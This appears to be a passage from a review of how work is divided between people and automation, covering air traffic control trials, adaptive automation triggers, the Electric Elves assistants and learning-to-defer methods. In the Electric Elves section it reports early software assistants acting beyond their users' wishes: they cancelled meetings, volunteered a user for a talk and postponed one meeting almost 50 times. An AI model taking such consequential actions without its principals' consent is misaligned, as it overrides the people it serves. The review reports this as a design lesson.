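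Controllers rarely delegated a problem to STAR completely. With STAR running, they attached a strategy or a delayed instruction to 75% of the clusters. They delegated 63% of those to STAR, but only 24% of the delegated ones completely, or about 11% of all clusters. Often the radar controller let STAR send the first turn and then put the aircraft back on its route earlier than STAR would have. Debernard and colleagues take this as proof that controllers were monitoring properly. It also means that the radar controller kept taking back a function from a system that was supposed to reduce the controller's workload.

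The wide spacing STAR kept between aircraft explains much of this. It kept them at least 12 nautical miles apart when the standard was 6, which may also be why aircraft usually used 1 to 2% less fuel with STAR switched off. A machine can follow a controller's strategy and still apply it in a way the controller finds clumsy.

The alarm that warns of an imminent conflict never went off, even at double traffic, which is an encouraging safety result. But the controllers had the common workspace in every condition, so the experiment can't show how they would have managed with their ordinary equipment. Guiost and colleagues report that delegation and shared information reduced workload. Debernard and colleagues' questionnaire results offer little support for this, because controllers didn't rate their workload as significantly lighter in either condition with STAR than in the one without it.

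### Should people always decide the allocation?

Hoc thinks a machine can hold authority but not responsibility. SAINTEX had authority over the conflicts it received, because it sent turns to the aircraft without further approval. If two of those aircraft had come too close, an inquiry would have questioned the controllers. Air traffic organisations still reason this way. Lea Sophie Trampitsch-Vink of Austria's air traffic service, Austro Control, told the international industry association CANSO that automation should "never take accountability away from operators or supervisors".

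From this Hoc concludes that people should always decide the allocation. The safety result from SPECTRA V1 is evidence against his conclusion, but too weak to refute it. The computer's allocation led to fewer near misses than the controllers' own, but the runs were in a fixed order and SAINTEX may have done more under one allocation than the other. The result is still a reason not to treat the controllers' preference for explicit allocation as evidence that it is safer. If a better experiment confirmed the result, keeping the decision with people would mean accepting more near misses for the sake of clear accountability.

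Hoc's premise also supports a weaker conclusion than the one he draws. People who will have to answer for the outcome need to be able to see and overrule an allocation, but they don't have to make every allocation themselves. The assisted condition in SPECTRA V2 met this requirement, since PLAF assigned the conflicts and the planning controller could veto its assignments. The veto also answered controllers' complaint about implicit allocation. But people may stop using a veto, as the drop in criticism suggests, and it is of little use when there are only seconds to act, as with airborne collision-avoidance systems. For conflicts several minutes away, letting the machine propose an allocation and the planning controller veto it seems a better rule than requiring people to start every transfer.

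### Trials in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since tested a different way to divide the work, assigning each whole flight to either a person or the machine. For *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control*, De Rooij (2025) worked with controllers from the Maastricht centre, which manages high-altitude traffic over Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and part of Germany. The centre is developing a system that would fully automate control of routine flights and leave complex ones in the same airspace to people.

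In de Rooij's first simulation, the controllers chose which flights to delegate and mostly ignored the on-screen suggestions. Most of them also rejected a scheme that gave the machine all the traffic in one area, preferring to divide flights according to how they interacted with one another. Splitting interacting flights between a person and a machine recreates the three-aircraft problem, because both then try to resolve the same conflict while controlling different aircraft.

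A later, more realistic experiment compared allocation based on interactions with allocation based on traffic flows. Controllers preferred the first, which was also slightly more efficient. De Rooij concludes that the machine must be able to issue the same instructions as a controller and apply the same agreements with neighbouring sectors, so that both have common ground. In another experiment, controllers differed in their judgments of individual flights but reliably identified the simplest and the most complex. A fixed rule could therefore plausibly allocate the clear cases and leave only the doubtful ones to controllers, which would be another exception to Hoc's "always".

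Other work in this period tested whether machines can do the controller's job. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) put two AI agents through an adapted version of the UK's basic course for trainee controllers. One agent follows rules drawn from interviews with experts, and the other searches for the best set of trajectories. Instructors watched each agent handle three half-hour simulations and graded it as they would a student. The agents failed their first assessment, although the project team told CANSO that the cause was a lack of processing power and that the design was sound. The test left out communication and covered coordination with other sectors only in part. An agent could therefore pass for its handling of traffic without anyone knowing whether it could do the teamwork that proved so difficult in SPECTRA and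 AMANDA.

In the United States, AI has entered daily operations in an advisory role. Slashdot's *FAA Expands AI Advice to Manage Air Traffic Congestion* (2026) reports that the Federal Aviation Administration is extending its SMART system to all 22 of its control centres. In less than eight weeks over Washington, SMART helped to reroute 180 flights, or three or four a day, saving an average of ten minutes each. This result concerns congestion, so it provides little evidence about how controllers and machines share conflicts.

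Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, describe a design closer to SPECTRA V2. Their assistant, CODA, has three modes. In the first it only monitors and informs, in the second it recommends an action and waits for confirmation, and in the third it starts an action and tells the controller, who can veto it. CODA changes mode according to the traffic, the tasks waiting and an estimate of the controller's readiness, which may draw on signals such as heart and brain activity. The third mode gives the controller the same veto that the planning controller had over PLAF, but CODA may use this mode only for supporting tasks. Preventing collisions, the work that SAINTEX shared, stays entirely with the controller. The designers set these limits in part through workshops with expert controllers,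 and have yet to show that the modes improve performance at full scale.

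## Simulators that shift work according to the operator's workload

Adaptive systems like CODA can take over work in busy periods and return it to people in quiet ones. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which draws mainly on industrial plants, is the classic account of why operators need that work.

Designers automate what they can and leave operators to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But operators who only watch lose the practice they need for taking over. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner makes it swing above and below the target. An expert who has spent a long time watching may perform like a beginner. Operators also tend to take over when something has gone wrong and the process needs more skill than usual.

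Watching doesn't keep operators well informed either. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Operators who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, and someone who suddenly has to take over has no time for this. One of Bainbridge's remedies is a short spell of hands-on control in every shift.

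### Ten minutes of manual control

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested a version of this remedy in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*. In three 30-minute sessions on a flight simulation, participants did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand while automation monitored the engine gauges. Participants also had to notice the automation's occasional failures.

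One group took over the gauges for ten minutes in the middle of the second session, then returned them to the automation. The researchers call this model-based allocation because they timed it by a general expectation of when people's monitoring gets worse. In a second group, which used performance-based allocation, only participants who had been missing too many failures took over the gauges. Control groups left the gauges to the automation throughout.

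All the groups detected few failures in the first 40 minutes. After the ten minutes of manual control, both adaptive groups detected significantly more than before, although the automation was running the gauges again. The control groups had spent just as long in the simulator, so practice with the other tasks doesn't explain the difference. Some of the improvement in the performance-based group could be due to chance, because people chosen for having just done badly tend to do better next time anyway. But that can't explain the improvement in the model-based group, where everyone took over the gauges however well they had been doing.

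The experiment does not show why manual control helped. It may have reminded participants what a fault looks like, or it may simply have broken the monotony. A control group that spent the ten minutes on another new task would have helped to separate these explanations. The experiment lasted only an hour and a half, so it bears on Bainbridge's point about attention rather than on the loss of skill over months or years.

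### What can trigger a change

The 1996 experiment used two of the five families of trigger that researchers on adaptive automation commonly distinguish.

| Trigger | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Critical event | An aircraft detects an anti-aircraft radar and switches on its defences | The event may come when the operator needs no help |
| Measured performance | The operator misses too many faults | Help arrives only after performance has dropped |
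| Physiological state | Brain activity or heart rate suggests overload | The signals are noisy and differ between people |
| Predictive model | A schedule shows more work coming than one person can do | The forecast may be wrong for this operator on this day |
| Combination | A high heart rate brings help only during the approach to land | The operator finds the switching harder to predict |

*Toward a Characterization of Adaptive Systems* (Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes, 2012) instead sorts triggers by where the information comes from: the operator, the system, the environment, the task or mission, or the time and place. Performance and physiology both count as operator triggers. The scheme's advantage for designers is that it includes triggers that don't require judging anyone's state of mind, such as the phase of flight or the distance to the runway. A trigger based on the current task is harder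 to use, because the machine must first identify which task the person is doing without constantly prompting them.

Feigh and colleagues also observe that researchers have concentrated on when to switch automation on and said less about how long it should stay on or when it should switch off. Switching it off can be more dangerous than switching it on, since autopilots that disengaged unexpectedly have contributed to accidents.

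### Using signals from the body

Physiological triggers appeal to researchers because a rise in effort may show up before performance suffers. At NASA's Langley Research Center, Alan Pope, Edward Bogart and Debra Bartolome (1995) built a system that switched a tracking task between manual and automatic control according to the participant's brain waves. They compared several measures of engagement, meaning how actively a person is attending to the task. The one that later researchers adopted uses the electrical power in three frequency bands of the electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording from electrodes on the scalp:

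engagement index = beta / (alpha + theta)

Beta waves tend to accompany alertness, while the slower alpha and theta waves tend to accompany relaxation or drowsiness. If beta power is 6 units, alpha 8 and theta 4, the index is 6 / (8 + 4) = 0.5. If the person relaxes and alpha rises to 12, the index falls to 6 / (12 + 4), or about 0.38.

Under negative feedback, the system gave the person the tracking task when engagement fell and automated it when engagement rose. Under positive feedback it did the reverse. Pope and colleagues reasoned that if the index was valid, the task would switch between manual and automatic in short, regular cycles under negative feedback, because each switch would push engagement back the other way. Under positive feedback the cycles would be longer and less regular. Rapid switching would be a nuisance in a real cockpit, but under negative feedback in this experiment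 it was a sign that the index was valid. Comparing the two conditions rules out the possibility that the system would have switched in the same way whatever the index measured.

Lawrence Prinzel and colleagues later used the index to control the workload itself. Their 2000 experiment improved performance and reduced workload on simple tracking tasks, according to Feigh and colleagues. A further experiment, published in 2003, added two control groups. One group's task switched at random. In the other, a yoked control, each participant received the sequence of switches that another participant's brain activity had produced. The participants whose own EEG controlled the switching tracked better and reported lower workload. Because the yoked group's switches came at the same times, the benefit came from matching the changes to the individual, not just from having some automation or a change of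 activity.

Glenn Wilson and Christopher Russell (2007) moved to a harder task, in which operators supervised several simulated drones. They trained a neural network to recognise high and low workload from each operator's physiological signals. When it detected high workload, the simulation slowed the drones down to give the operator more time. Operators did better with this aid than with no aid or with aid at random times, which shows that the timing mattered. The improvement was greater when Wilson and Russell set the difficulty that triggered the aid for each operator individually than when they used a group average.

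The operator kept all of their functions when the drones slowed down. The experiment therefore supports using physiological signals as a trigger, but it doesn't test what happens when a function passes between the operator and the machine. A commander in the field may also be unable to slow the mission down.

Raja Parasuraman, Keryl Cosenzo and Ewart de Visser (2009) used the operator's performance to trigger a shift of work to the machine. Their participants supervised simulated air and ground vehicles on a reconnaissance mission, identifying targets, planning routes, answering messages and watching a map for changes. In one condition they did everything by hand, and in another they had an automatic system for recognising targets. In the adaptive condition, this system came on only if the participant noticed too few changes on the map.

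Both adaptive and fixed automation reduced workload and improved situation awareness compared with manual control. Adaptive automation reduced workload more than fixed automation, and participants noticed more of the changes. The comparison with fixed automation is important because, without it, the benefit could be attributed simply to having a recognition system. However, the measure that triggered the adaptive automation was also one of the main outcomes, so the experiment's strongest evidence is that the system improved what it was monitoring.

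### Why one threshold is not enough

When an adaptive system takes over a function from an overloaded operator, it lowers the workload it is measuring. If it uses the same workload threshold to take the function and to give it back, this drop can make it hand the function back.

Suppose a system estimates an operator's workload every minute on a scale from 0 to 1. One function, such as planning a drone's route, adds 0.15 to that workload. With a single threshold of 0.7, the machine takes the function when the estimate is above the threshold and returns it when the estimate is below. With two thresholds, the machine takes the function above 0.7 but returns it only below 0.5. In the table, "total demand" is the workload the operator would have if they performed every function.

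| Minute | Total demand | Reading with one threshold | Result | Reading with two thresholds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.65 | Operator keeps it | 0.65 | Operator keeps it |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.72 | Machine takes it | 0.72 | Machine takes it |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.57 | Machine returns it | 0.57 | Machine keeps it |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.72 | Machine takes it | 0.57 | Machine keeps it |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.53 | Machine returns it | 0.53 | Machine keeps it |
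| 6 | 0.64 | 0.64 | Operator keeps it | 0.49 | Machine returns it |
| 7 | 0.64 | 0.64 | Operator keeps it | 0.64 | Operator keeps it |

The single threshold causes four handovers in seven minutes, compared with two for the pair. If demand had stayed at 0.72 for an hour, the single threshold would have moved the function every minute, while the pair would have moved it once. Each handover also takes some attention, so frequent handovers add to the workload they are meant to reduce. Engineers call the use of two thresholds hysteresis. A household thermostat works the same way, switching the heating on at one temperature and off at a slightly higher one.

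A function returned to the operator must add less than 0.2 to the operator's workload, because the gap between the two thresholds is 0.2. The machine returns the function when the workload is just below 0.5. A function that adds 0.15 raises the workload to almost 0.65, which is still below the upper threshold of 0.7, but one that adds 0.25 raises it to almost 0.75, and the machine immediately takes the function back.

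Errors in the estimate make the condition stricter. If a reading can be wrong by an amount *e* in either direction, the true workload at the moment of return may be as high as 0.5 + *e*, and the next reading may be too high by *e* again. If *r* is the workload the function adds, the system is safe from bouncing only when

*r* + 2*e* < 0.2

For a function that adds 0.15, the estimate has to be accurate to within 0.025. Physiological measures are unlikely to be that precise, so a designer would also have to average the readings over time or set a minimum interval between handovers. Either would delay relief when demand jumps. The designer could also move only part of a function, which makes *r* smaller. Lagu, in *Adaptive function allocation for human-machine systems*, treats how much to move as a separate decision from what triggers the move. Lagu's first experiment compared complete with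 partial reallocation, and performance triggers with heart-rate triggers.

Using two thresholds also makes coordination harder. In the example, the machine takes the function when total demand passes 0.70 and returns it when demand falls below 0.65. At a demand of 0.68, the operator has the function if demand has been rising from a low level, and the machine has it if demand has been falling from a peak. Operators therefore can't tell which functions are theirs from how busy they are, so the display has to show them. If demand settles at 0.68 after a peak, the machine also keeps the function indefinitely, although the operator could manage it. This raises again Bainbridge's concern about lost practice. A wider gap between the thresholds makes both problems worse.

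### Calling plays

Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman proposed letting the operator decide what work to give the machine, and making it quick to hand over. Their system, Playbook, is named after the book of rehearsed moves that an American football team uses. A coach can call a play with a word or two because the players already know their parts. Similarly, an operator supervising drones might call a play for watching a road, and either leave the details to the machine or specify the drone and its route.

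According to Feigh and colleagues, the strength of delegation is that the supervisor chooses which tasks to delegate, how the machine should do them, and how much to monitor and approve. This requires the supervisor and the machine to share a model of how each task breaks down into smaller ones. The supervisor can then delegate a whole task or a single step, much as controllers did with STAR. A single level of automation can't describe this arrangement, because one part of a task may be fully automatic while another is manual.

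Parasuraman, Miller and colleagues (2005) tested a simple version in RoboFlag, a computer game in which participants supervised a team of robots trying to capture an opponent's flag. Participants could direct robots by hand, call automated plays, or do both. They performed best when they could use both, though their workload rose slightly. Because the experiment also tested each method by itself, the result shows a benefit from having the choice. In another experiment, flexible control helped people supervising four robots, but the benefit disappeared with eight, perhaps because supervising that many left too little attention for delegating.

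Feigh and colleagues cite older scheduling research which found that people stop planning ahead when they are very busy, and that the time they spend working out the best order for their tasks can cancel out the gain from using it. A play shortens the instruction, but the operator still has to notice that help is needed and pick the right play.

Nathan Bailey and colleagues (2006) compared an adaptive system, which used EEG to switch a tracking task, with an adaptable system, in which participants switched the task themselves. Participants using the adaptive system reported lower workload and knew more about their instrument settings. But the two systems were tested in separate experiments, so differences between the groups could have contributed to these results.

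Other comparisons favour adaptable automation, in which the operator changes the allocation, over adaptive automation, in which the machine does. *Adaptive Automation* (Bernabei and Costantino, 2024), a review of 181 documents, cites experiments in which operators had less workload, fatigue and anxiety, and more confidence, with adaptable automation. It also cites experiments in which hybrid automation, where the authority to change the allocation can pass between person and machine, produced better performance and lower workload than either.

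These results conflict less than they appear to. Deciding when to switch takes attention, and so does dealing with an unexpected switch. Which takes more depends on how many things the operator is already supervising and how simple the switch is. A plausible rule for a drone operator is to call plays in normal conditions and let the machine propose one when the workload becomes too high, with a veto like the one in SPECTRA V2.

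### Scoring cockpit allocations in simulation

Experiments with people can compare only a few allocations at a time. Johnson's *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies* describes a NASA-funded project at the Georgia Institute of Technology that therefore simulated the pilot as well as the aircraft. The researchers modelled an airliner descending into Los Angeles, with four ways of dividing the work.

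In the highly automated version, air traffic control sends its instructions straight to the flight management system by data link. In the mostly automated version, the pilot receives the instructions and enters them in the computer. In the mixed version, the automation follows the route across the ground and the pilot manages the descent. In the mostly manual version, the pilot sets each heading, altitude and speed, and the autopilot flies to them.

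The model contains 21 functions, from controlling airspeed to keeping the flight within the rules. Coherency is the share of these functions assigned entirely to the pilot or entirely to the automation. A mismatch is a function that the automation performs while the pilot remains responsible for the outcome. The table's figures for pilot actions are averages from simulated flights with no limit on how many tasks the pilot could do at once.

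| Allocation | Pilot's actions per flight | Coherency | Mismatches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly automated | 543 | 67% | 3 |
| Mostly automated | 544 | 71% | 2 |
| Mixed | 902 | 67% | 1 |
| Mostly manual | 773 | 76% | 0 |

The mixed version required the most actions because the pilot had to operate the controls for the descent and also monitor the automation steering the route. Dynamic allocation therefore risks adding to the operator's work when it shifts tasks to the machine. In the model, a pilot flying mostly by hand would have had about 17% more actions to perform after handing over the route.

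Johnson concludes that automation changed the nature of the pilot's work without reducing the total, since the highly automated and mostly manual versions did not differ significantly. The evidence that the total did not fall is weak, because the highly automated version required about 30% fewer actions. This difference was not statistically significant partly because the researchers deliberately varied the scenarios and the pilot's style of working, which spread the results widely. The change in the nature of the work is clearer, because most of the actions in the two more automated versions were monitoring.

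The mismatch score depends on a judgement about responsibility. The mostly manual version scores zero because the model treats a certified autopilot as responsible for the basic control of heading, airspeed and vertical speed. If only people can be responsible, as Hoc holds, those three functions become mismatches in every version, and the scores rise to 6, 5, 4 and 3, with the order unchanged.

No single allocation was best in all conditions. When air traffic control delayed the descent, the two more automated allocations spent about 620 to 650 seconds well off the planned vertical path, compared with about 435 for the other two. With an unexpected tailwind, the more automated allocations did better. This supports changing the allocation during the flight, and Johnson suggests that an aircraft could calculate the scores as it flies and identify a better division of work. The project kept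 each allocation fixed for the whole flight, so its results exclude the work of switching, and it left the comparison with real pilots to future research.

### From the laboratory to daily use

After three decades of experiments, adaptive automation that responds to the operator's state remains rare outside the laboratory. *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation*, a review for the US Army by Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024), covers a decade of aviation research and includes 133 articles that passed screening. Most were literature reviews or design proposals, and only 13 applied adaptive automation in some form. Even that count is too high, because one of the 13 tested how easily people could use a display for managing fleets of aircraft, and another used simulated flight to predict when pilots would become disoriented.

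The strongest result in the group for a physiological trigger came from a realistic air traffic control simulation, in which an EEG measure of workload switched on automation during periods of high demand. This improved the controllers' performance and reduced their workload. Another study used EEG measurements in real flight to predict when a pilot would fail to notice an alarm. Such predictions could trigger an adaptive system, but they don't show that pilots would perform better if the system then took over some of their work.

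Bernabei and Costantino found few concrete uses in manufacturing, and report that factories have seldom reproduced the experiments comparing adaptive, adaptable and hybrid automation. They describe adaptive automation as established in aeronautics and the car industry, which seems to contradict the Army review, but the two probably define the term differently. Feigh and colleagues count as adaptive both cars that change steering sensitivity with speed and airliners that suppress minor warnings during take-off and landing. These systems respond to speed or phase of flight, which a machine can measure far more reliably than a person's workload. They also leave the driver steering and the pilots flying, so a mistaken trigger doesn't cause confusion about who is in control.

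## Software assistants that decide when to ask a person

In most of the simulator experiments, the operator was at the controls and could take over a function as soon as the machine returned it. An assistant that manages a person's diary can't rely on this, because the person may be driving, in another meeting or ignoring the message. The assistant therefore has to decide whether to ask, how long to wait for an answer, and what to do if none comes.

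Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe dealt with this problem in Electric Elves, a system that ran their research group's daily arrangements at the University of Southern California in 2000 (*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, 2002).

### Electric Elves

Each member of the group had a software assistant called Friday. It could reschedule meetings, offer its user as a speaker, order lunch and post the user's location on a web page. It tracked some users through a GPS receiver attached to a handheld computer, and it asked questions through the handheld, a mobile phone or a dialog box on the user's workstation.

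The most common decision, and the hardest, was whether the user would get to a meeting on time. The user usually knew better than Friday, but waiting for an answer while everyone else sat in the meeting room wasted their time.

The first version of Friday learned from examples. When a decision came up, it recorded about a dozen facts about the situation, then asked the user what to do and whether it should make such decisions alone in future. A standard learning program turned the answers into two decision trees, which are branching series of questions about the situation, one to choose the action and the other to choose whether to ask first.

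Early tests went well, but when the second tree led Friday to ask a person, it waited indefinitely for an answer. The researchers added a five-minute limit, after which Friday acted alone. Performance improved, but some of the remaining mistakes were serious. Milind Tambe's assistant cancelled a meeting with the division director and volunteered him for a talk he didn't want to give. In both cases it had generalised too far from a few examples. David Pynadath's assistant cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time limit ran out. Another assistant postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, because it was correctly applying a rule it had learned.

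Waiting indefinitely corresponds to level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, and acting after five minutes is close to level 6. Neither rule suited every meeting, because the harm from waiting and from a wrong decision both varied.

### Planning a sequence of handovers

Scerri and colleagues concluded that Friday should not treat a handover as a single, final choice. They replaced that choice with a "transfer-of-control strategy", a planned sequence that can pass the decision back and forth and change the group's arrangements to gain time.

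Each strategy is written as a string of letters. H gives the decision to the human user, A gives it to the assistant, and D changes the arrangements, for instance by postponing the meeting. The old five-minute rule is H(5)A, in which the assistant asks the user, waits up to five minutes for an answer, and then decides alone. In the strategy HDA, the assistant asks, postpones the meeting if no answer comes, waits a little longer, and finally decides alone. Postponing the meeting inconveniences the other attendees, but less than leaving them waiting in a room without news.

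To compare strategies, the assistant needs estimates of how good each party's decision would be, how likely the user is to answer by a given time, how much harm it would do to keep the group waiting, and how much harm and benefit a postponement would bring.

### How long to wait for an answer

Suppose the machine asks the person, waits until time *T*, and then decides alone. The person answers at a constant rate λ, so the average reply takes 1/λ minutes. A decision by the person is worth q_h and one by the machine q_a, and W(t) is the cost of having waited until time t. The expected value of the strategy is

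V(T) = ∫₀ᵀ λe^(−λt) [q_h − W(t)] dt + e^(−λT) [q_a − W(T)]

The integral covers answers that arrive before T. The last term covers the case in which none arrives, which has probability e^(−λT). Differentiating with respect to T gives

V′(T) = e^(−λT) [λ(q_h − q_a) − W′(T)]

The value keeps rising as long as λ(q_h − q_a) is greater than W′(T). If the cost of waiting grows faster and faster, the machine should therefore stop waiting when

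W′(t) = λ(q_h − q_a)

The left side is the loss from waiting one more minute, and the right side is the chance of an answer in that minute multiplied by the improvement the answer would bring.

If a person answers at a rate of 0.2 per minute, the quality gap is 4, and the penalty for waiting is W(t) = 0.04t², then waiting adds a penalty of 0.08t per minute and an expected benefit of 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 per minute. The two are equal at t = 10, so the machine should wait up to ten minutes. The person has about an 86% chance of answering by then. On average, this is worth 2.27 more than deciding alone at once, compared with 2.00 more for waiting up to five minutes or for waiting until the person answers.

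The best waiting time depends heavily on the situation. The table keeps the same waiting cost and uses the average reply times that Scerri and colleagues assumed for a user at a workstation and for one reachable only by handheld computer.

| Situation | Average reply | Quality gap | Longest useful wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the desk, ordinary decision | 5 minutes | 4 | 10 minutes |
| At the desk, minor decision | 5 minutes | 1 | 2.5 minutes |
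| Away, ordinary decision | 60 minutes | 4 | 50 seconds |
| Away, serious decision | 60 minutes | 40 | 8 minutes 20 seconds |

The machine should wait less time for a person who replies slowly, because each minute is less likely to bring an answer. In the last row, the chance of a reply in the time available is only about 13%, so the machine would probably have to make a serious decision alone. A delaying action helps in this case.

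If ten minutes have passed without an answer in the first case, the machine can postpone the meeting by ten minutes. This doesn't recover what has already been lost, but the loss from waiting then grows as it did at the start, so another minute adds 0.08(t − 10). The machine can wait until minute 20, when this reaches 0.8. Because it faces the same problem as at the start, the postponement is worth 2.27, and the machine should postpone if doing so causes the group a smaller loss than that.

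A five-minute postponement at the same point would be worth only 0.74. One long delay is therefore better than a string of short ones, unless the extra length bothers the others a great deal. The example also shows how an assistant could postpone a meeting 50 times. If every ten-minute postponement carried the same penalty of less than 2.27, the calculation would favour another one each time. Friday's designers increased the penalty for repeated delays and effectively ruled out a fourth.

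The rule depends on each minute of waiting doing more harm than the last. If every minute does the same harm and the person's chance of answering stays constant, the comparison between waiting and deciding never changes, so the machine should either decide at once or wait indefinitely. Scerri and colleagues likewise conclude from their general model that in some settings the best strategy is to hand over the decision and wait.

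### Letting the situation choose the strategy

A real user moves around, so the chance of a quick reply changes while Friday waits. Scerri and colleagues handled this with a Markov decision process, a model that lists the possible states of a situation, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the reward for each step. An algorithm then finds the action in each state that gives the highest expected total reward, and this set of choices is called a policy.

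Friday's model had 2,800 states for each meeting, combining facts such as the user's location, the time until the meeting, earlier postponements and whether the user had replied. Friday could ask the user, wait, postpone the meeting by various amounts, or announce that the user would or would not attend. The rewards reflected the value of the meeting and of the user's presence, minus penalties for rescheduling, keeping people waiting and interrupting the user. For one kind of meeting, the policy was to ask first, then wait, then postpone the meeting by 15 minutes if the user still hadn't replied or set off.

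The researchers' estimates show why one strategy would not suit every situation. For a small meeting with the user at the office, asking and then deciding alone scored 41.9, deciding alone immediately scored 14.8, and waiting indefinitely scored −277. For a large meeting with the user away from the department, asking first scored 14.6, no better than deciding alone, and adding a postponement reduced the score to 7.7.

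Some users also forbade Friday to move meetings to lunchtime, and some required it to ask them in certain situations. Friday was a form of adaptive automation because it normally decided when to hand over a decision, but these limits gave users a veto in advance. An advance veto suits someone who may be unreachable when the decision comes up, whereas the planning controllers in SPECTRA V2 could veto decisions on the spot.

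Ten people used the system between June and December 2000, and the assistants ran around the clock. They monitored nearly 700 meetings, fewer than 20 for some users and over 250 for others. Most users had about half their meetings postponed or cancelled, and Friday usually made at least half the postponements without asking. The assistants also ran seven auctions to choose speakers for research meetings. Friday settled five, and a person settled the other two because of unusual circumstances such as a first-time visitor.

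After the redesign, the assistants never repeated the serious mistakes of the first version, and their remaining errors were mostly questions asked a few minutes too early. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the users included the designers, who knew how the system worked and wanted it to succeed, and the researchers did not report how often users disagreed with a postponement. Users also adjusted to the assistants. The researchers report that some started coming to meetings a minute or two early in case Friday counted them as late and postponed the meeting.

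The auctions did not need such an elaborate method. Conditions varied so little from one auction to the next that the researchers could replace the general program with three lines of code. These let the team leader choose the speaker for a limited time, after which the assistant made the choice itself. On past auctions, the short version would have closed the bidding at nearly the same times as the general program. A strategy that changes is worth the added complexity only where reply times or costs change.

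### Learning which cases to pass on

Friday's designers had to estimate how good its decisions were compared with its user's. Machine-learning researchers have since developed methods that learn this from past cases. These methods mostly concern classification, such as deciding whether an X-ray shows a disease, and don't account for the harm that waiting can cause.

An older approach, rejection learning, lets a model pass on a case when it is uncertain, at a fixed penalty for each pass. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) objected in *Predict Responsibly* that this ignores how well the person will handle the case. For example, if a model is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment, rejection learning would send these cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should decide despite its uncertainty.

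In what they call learning to defer, the fixed penalty becomes the error the person would actually make. Training therefore minimises the errors of the person and model together:

total loss = sum over cases of [(1 − s) × model's loss + s × person's loss]

Here s is 1 if the model passes the case on and 0 if it doesn't. Madras and colleagues prove that the two methods are equivalent when the person's loss is the same on every case. Learning to defer helps when the person is better at some cases than others. It can also reduce unfairness, since a model can learn to pass on fewer cases about a group the person judges with bias. Their experiments supported both points but used simulated decision-makers, because data on real ones was hard to obtain.

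Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag put the method on firmer mathematical ground in 2020. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, restate their result. The best rule is to pass on a case when

P(person is right) ≥ P(model's most likely answer is right)

A model should pass a case to a person who is more likely to get it right. For example, if the model gives its best answer a 70% chance of being right, it should pass the case to a doctor who is right about such cases 80% of the time, but not to one who is right 60% of the time. It is hard to train a model to do this by counting errors, because a small adjustment to the model usually leaves the count unchanged. Mozannar and Sontag found a smooth substitute for the error count whose minimum gives the same rule. The model gets one additional output, meaning "defer", and training strengthens it on the cases that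 the person answered correctly.

This rule applies Friday's comparison of q_h with q_a to each case separately. Like the Fitts list, however, standard learning to defer fixes the comparison in advance. The model learns what the person was good at during training and defers as if this were still true on a Friday afternoon.

### When the person gets tired

People's performance can change within hours. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The radiologists' specificity, the share of healthy women they correctly cleared, fell from about 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning.

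To measure how much this reduces accuracy, the researchers trained systems to sort photographs into ten categories with help from a simulated person, whose accuracy over 50 pictures followed that of one of three real annotators. A standard system used the same rule throughout to decide which pictures to pass to the person. A second system varied its rule with the position in the sequence and whether the person had been right on earlier pictures. It was more accurate by 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 percentage points for the three annotators. The largest gain came with the annotator whose accuracy fell sharply after picture 30. When the researchers used the annotators' real answers, the gains were similar, though the smallest could have been due to chance.

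Most of the improvement came from learning the usual pattern of decline. Withholding all information about how the person was doing reduced performance by at most 0.36 points. That information became more useful when the person departed from the usual pattern, but the system can check the person's answers only on cases it has passed on. A system that has stopped consulting a tired radiologist can't tell when the radiologist has recovered, so Mou and colleagues suggest passing on an occasional case to find out. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) tests a method that keeps learning while the experts' accuracy and availability both change.

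Deferring cases to a person may itself reduce that person's accuracy. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) models a person whose accuracy rises during a short warm-up and then falls with each case received. Comparing the person and the software model one case at a time is then a mistake. Suppose the person is right 90% of the time when fresh and 70% after one case, and the model is right 85% of the time on the first case and 50% on the second. Case-by-case comparison sends both cases to the person, and the expected number of correct answers is 0.9 + 0.7 = 1.6. If the model keeps the first case and the person takes the second while fresh, the expected number is 0.85 + 0.9 = 1.75.

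Zhang and colleagues also use a Markov decision process, whose state includes the number of cases the person has already handled. They set upper and lower limits on the person's share of the work. In simulations, their method was more accurate than earlier ones for the same division of cases. The simulated people never recover within a session, so the simulations don't test whether the method can learn the value of a break.

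### One radiologist or two

A much simpler rule has succeeded in a large clinical trial. European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read each mammogram. In MASAI, a randomised trial in southwest Sweden, an AI system decided which examinations needed the second reading. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the cancers found and the workload.

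Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual two readings. In the AI group, the system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. For examinations scoring 8 or more, the system also marked suspicious areas on the images. Radiologists could see the risk score from the start but had instructions to turn on the marks only after reading the images themselves. The rules also covered software failures, which left 342 examinations without an AI analysis. Those examinations received the usual two readings.

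| Result | AI-supported screening | Two readings without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
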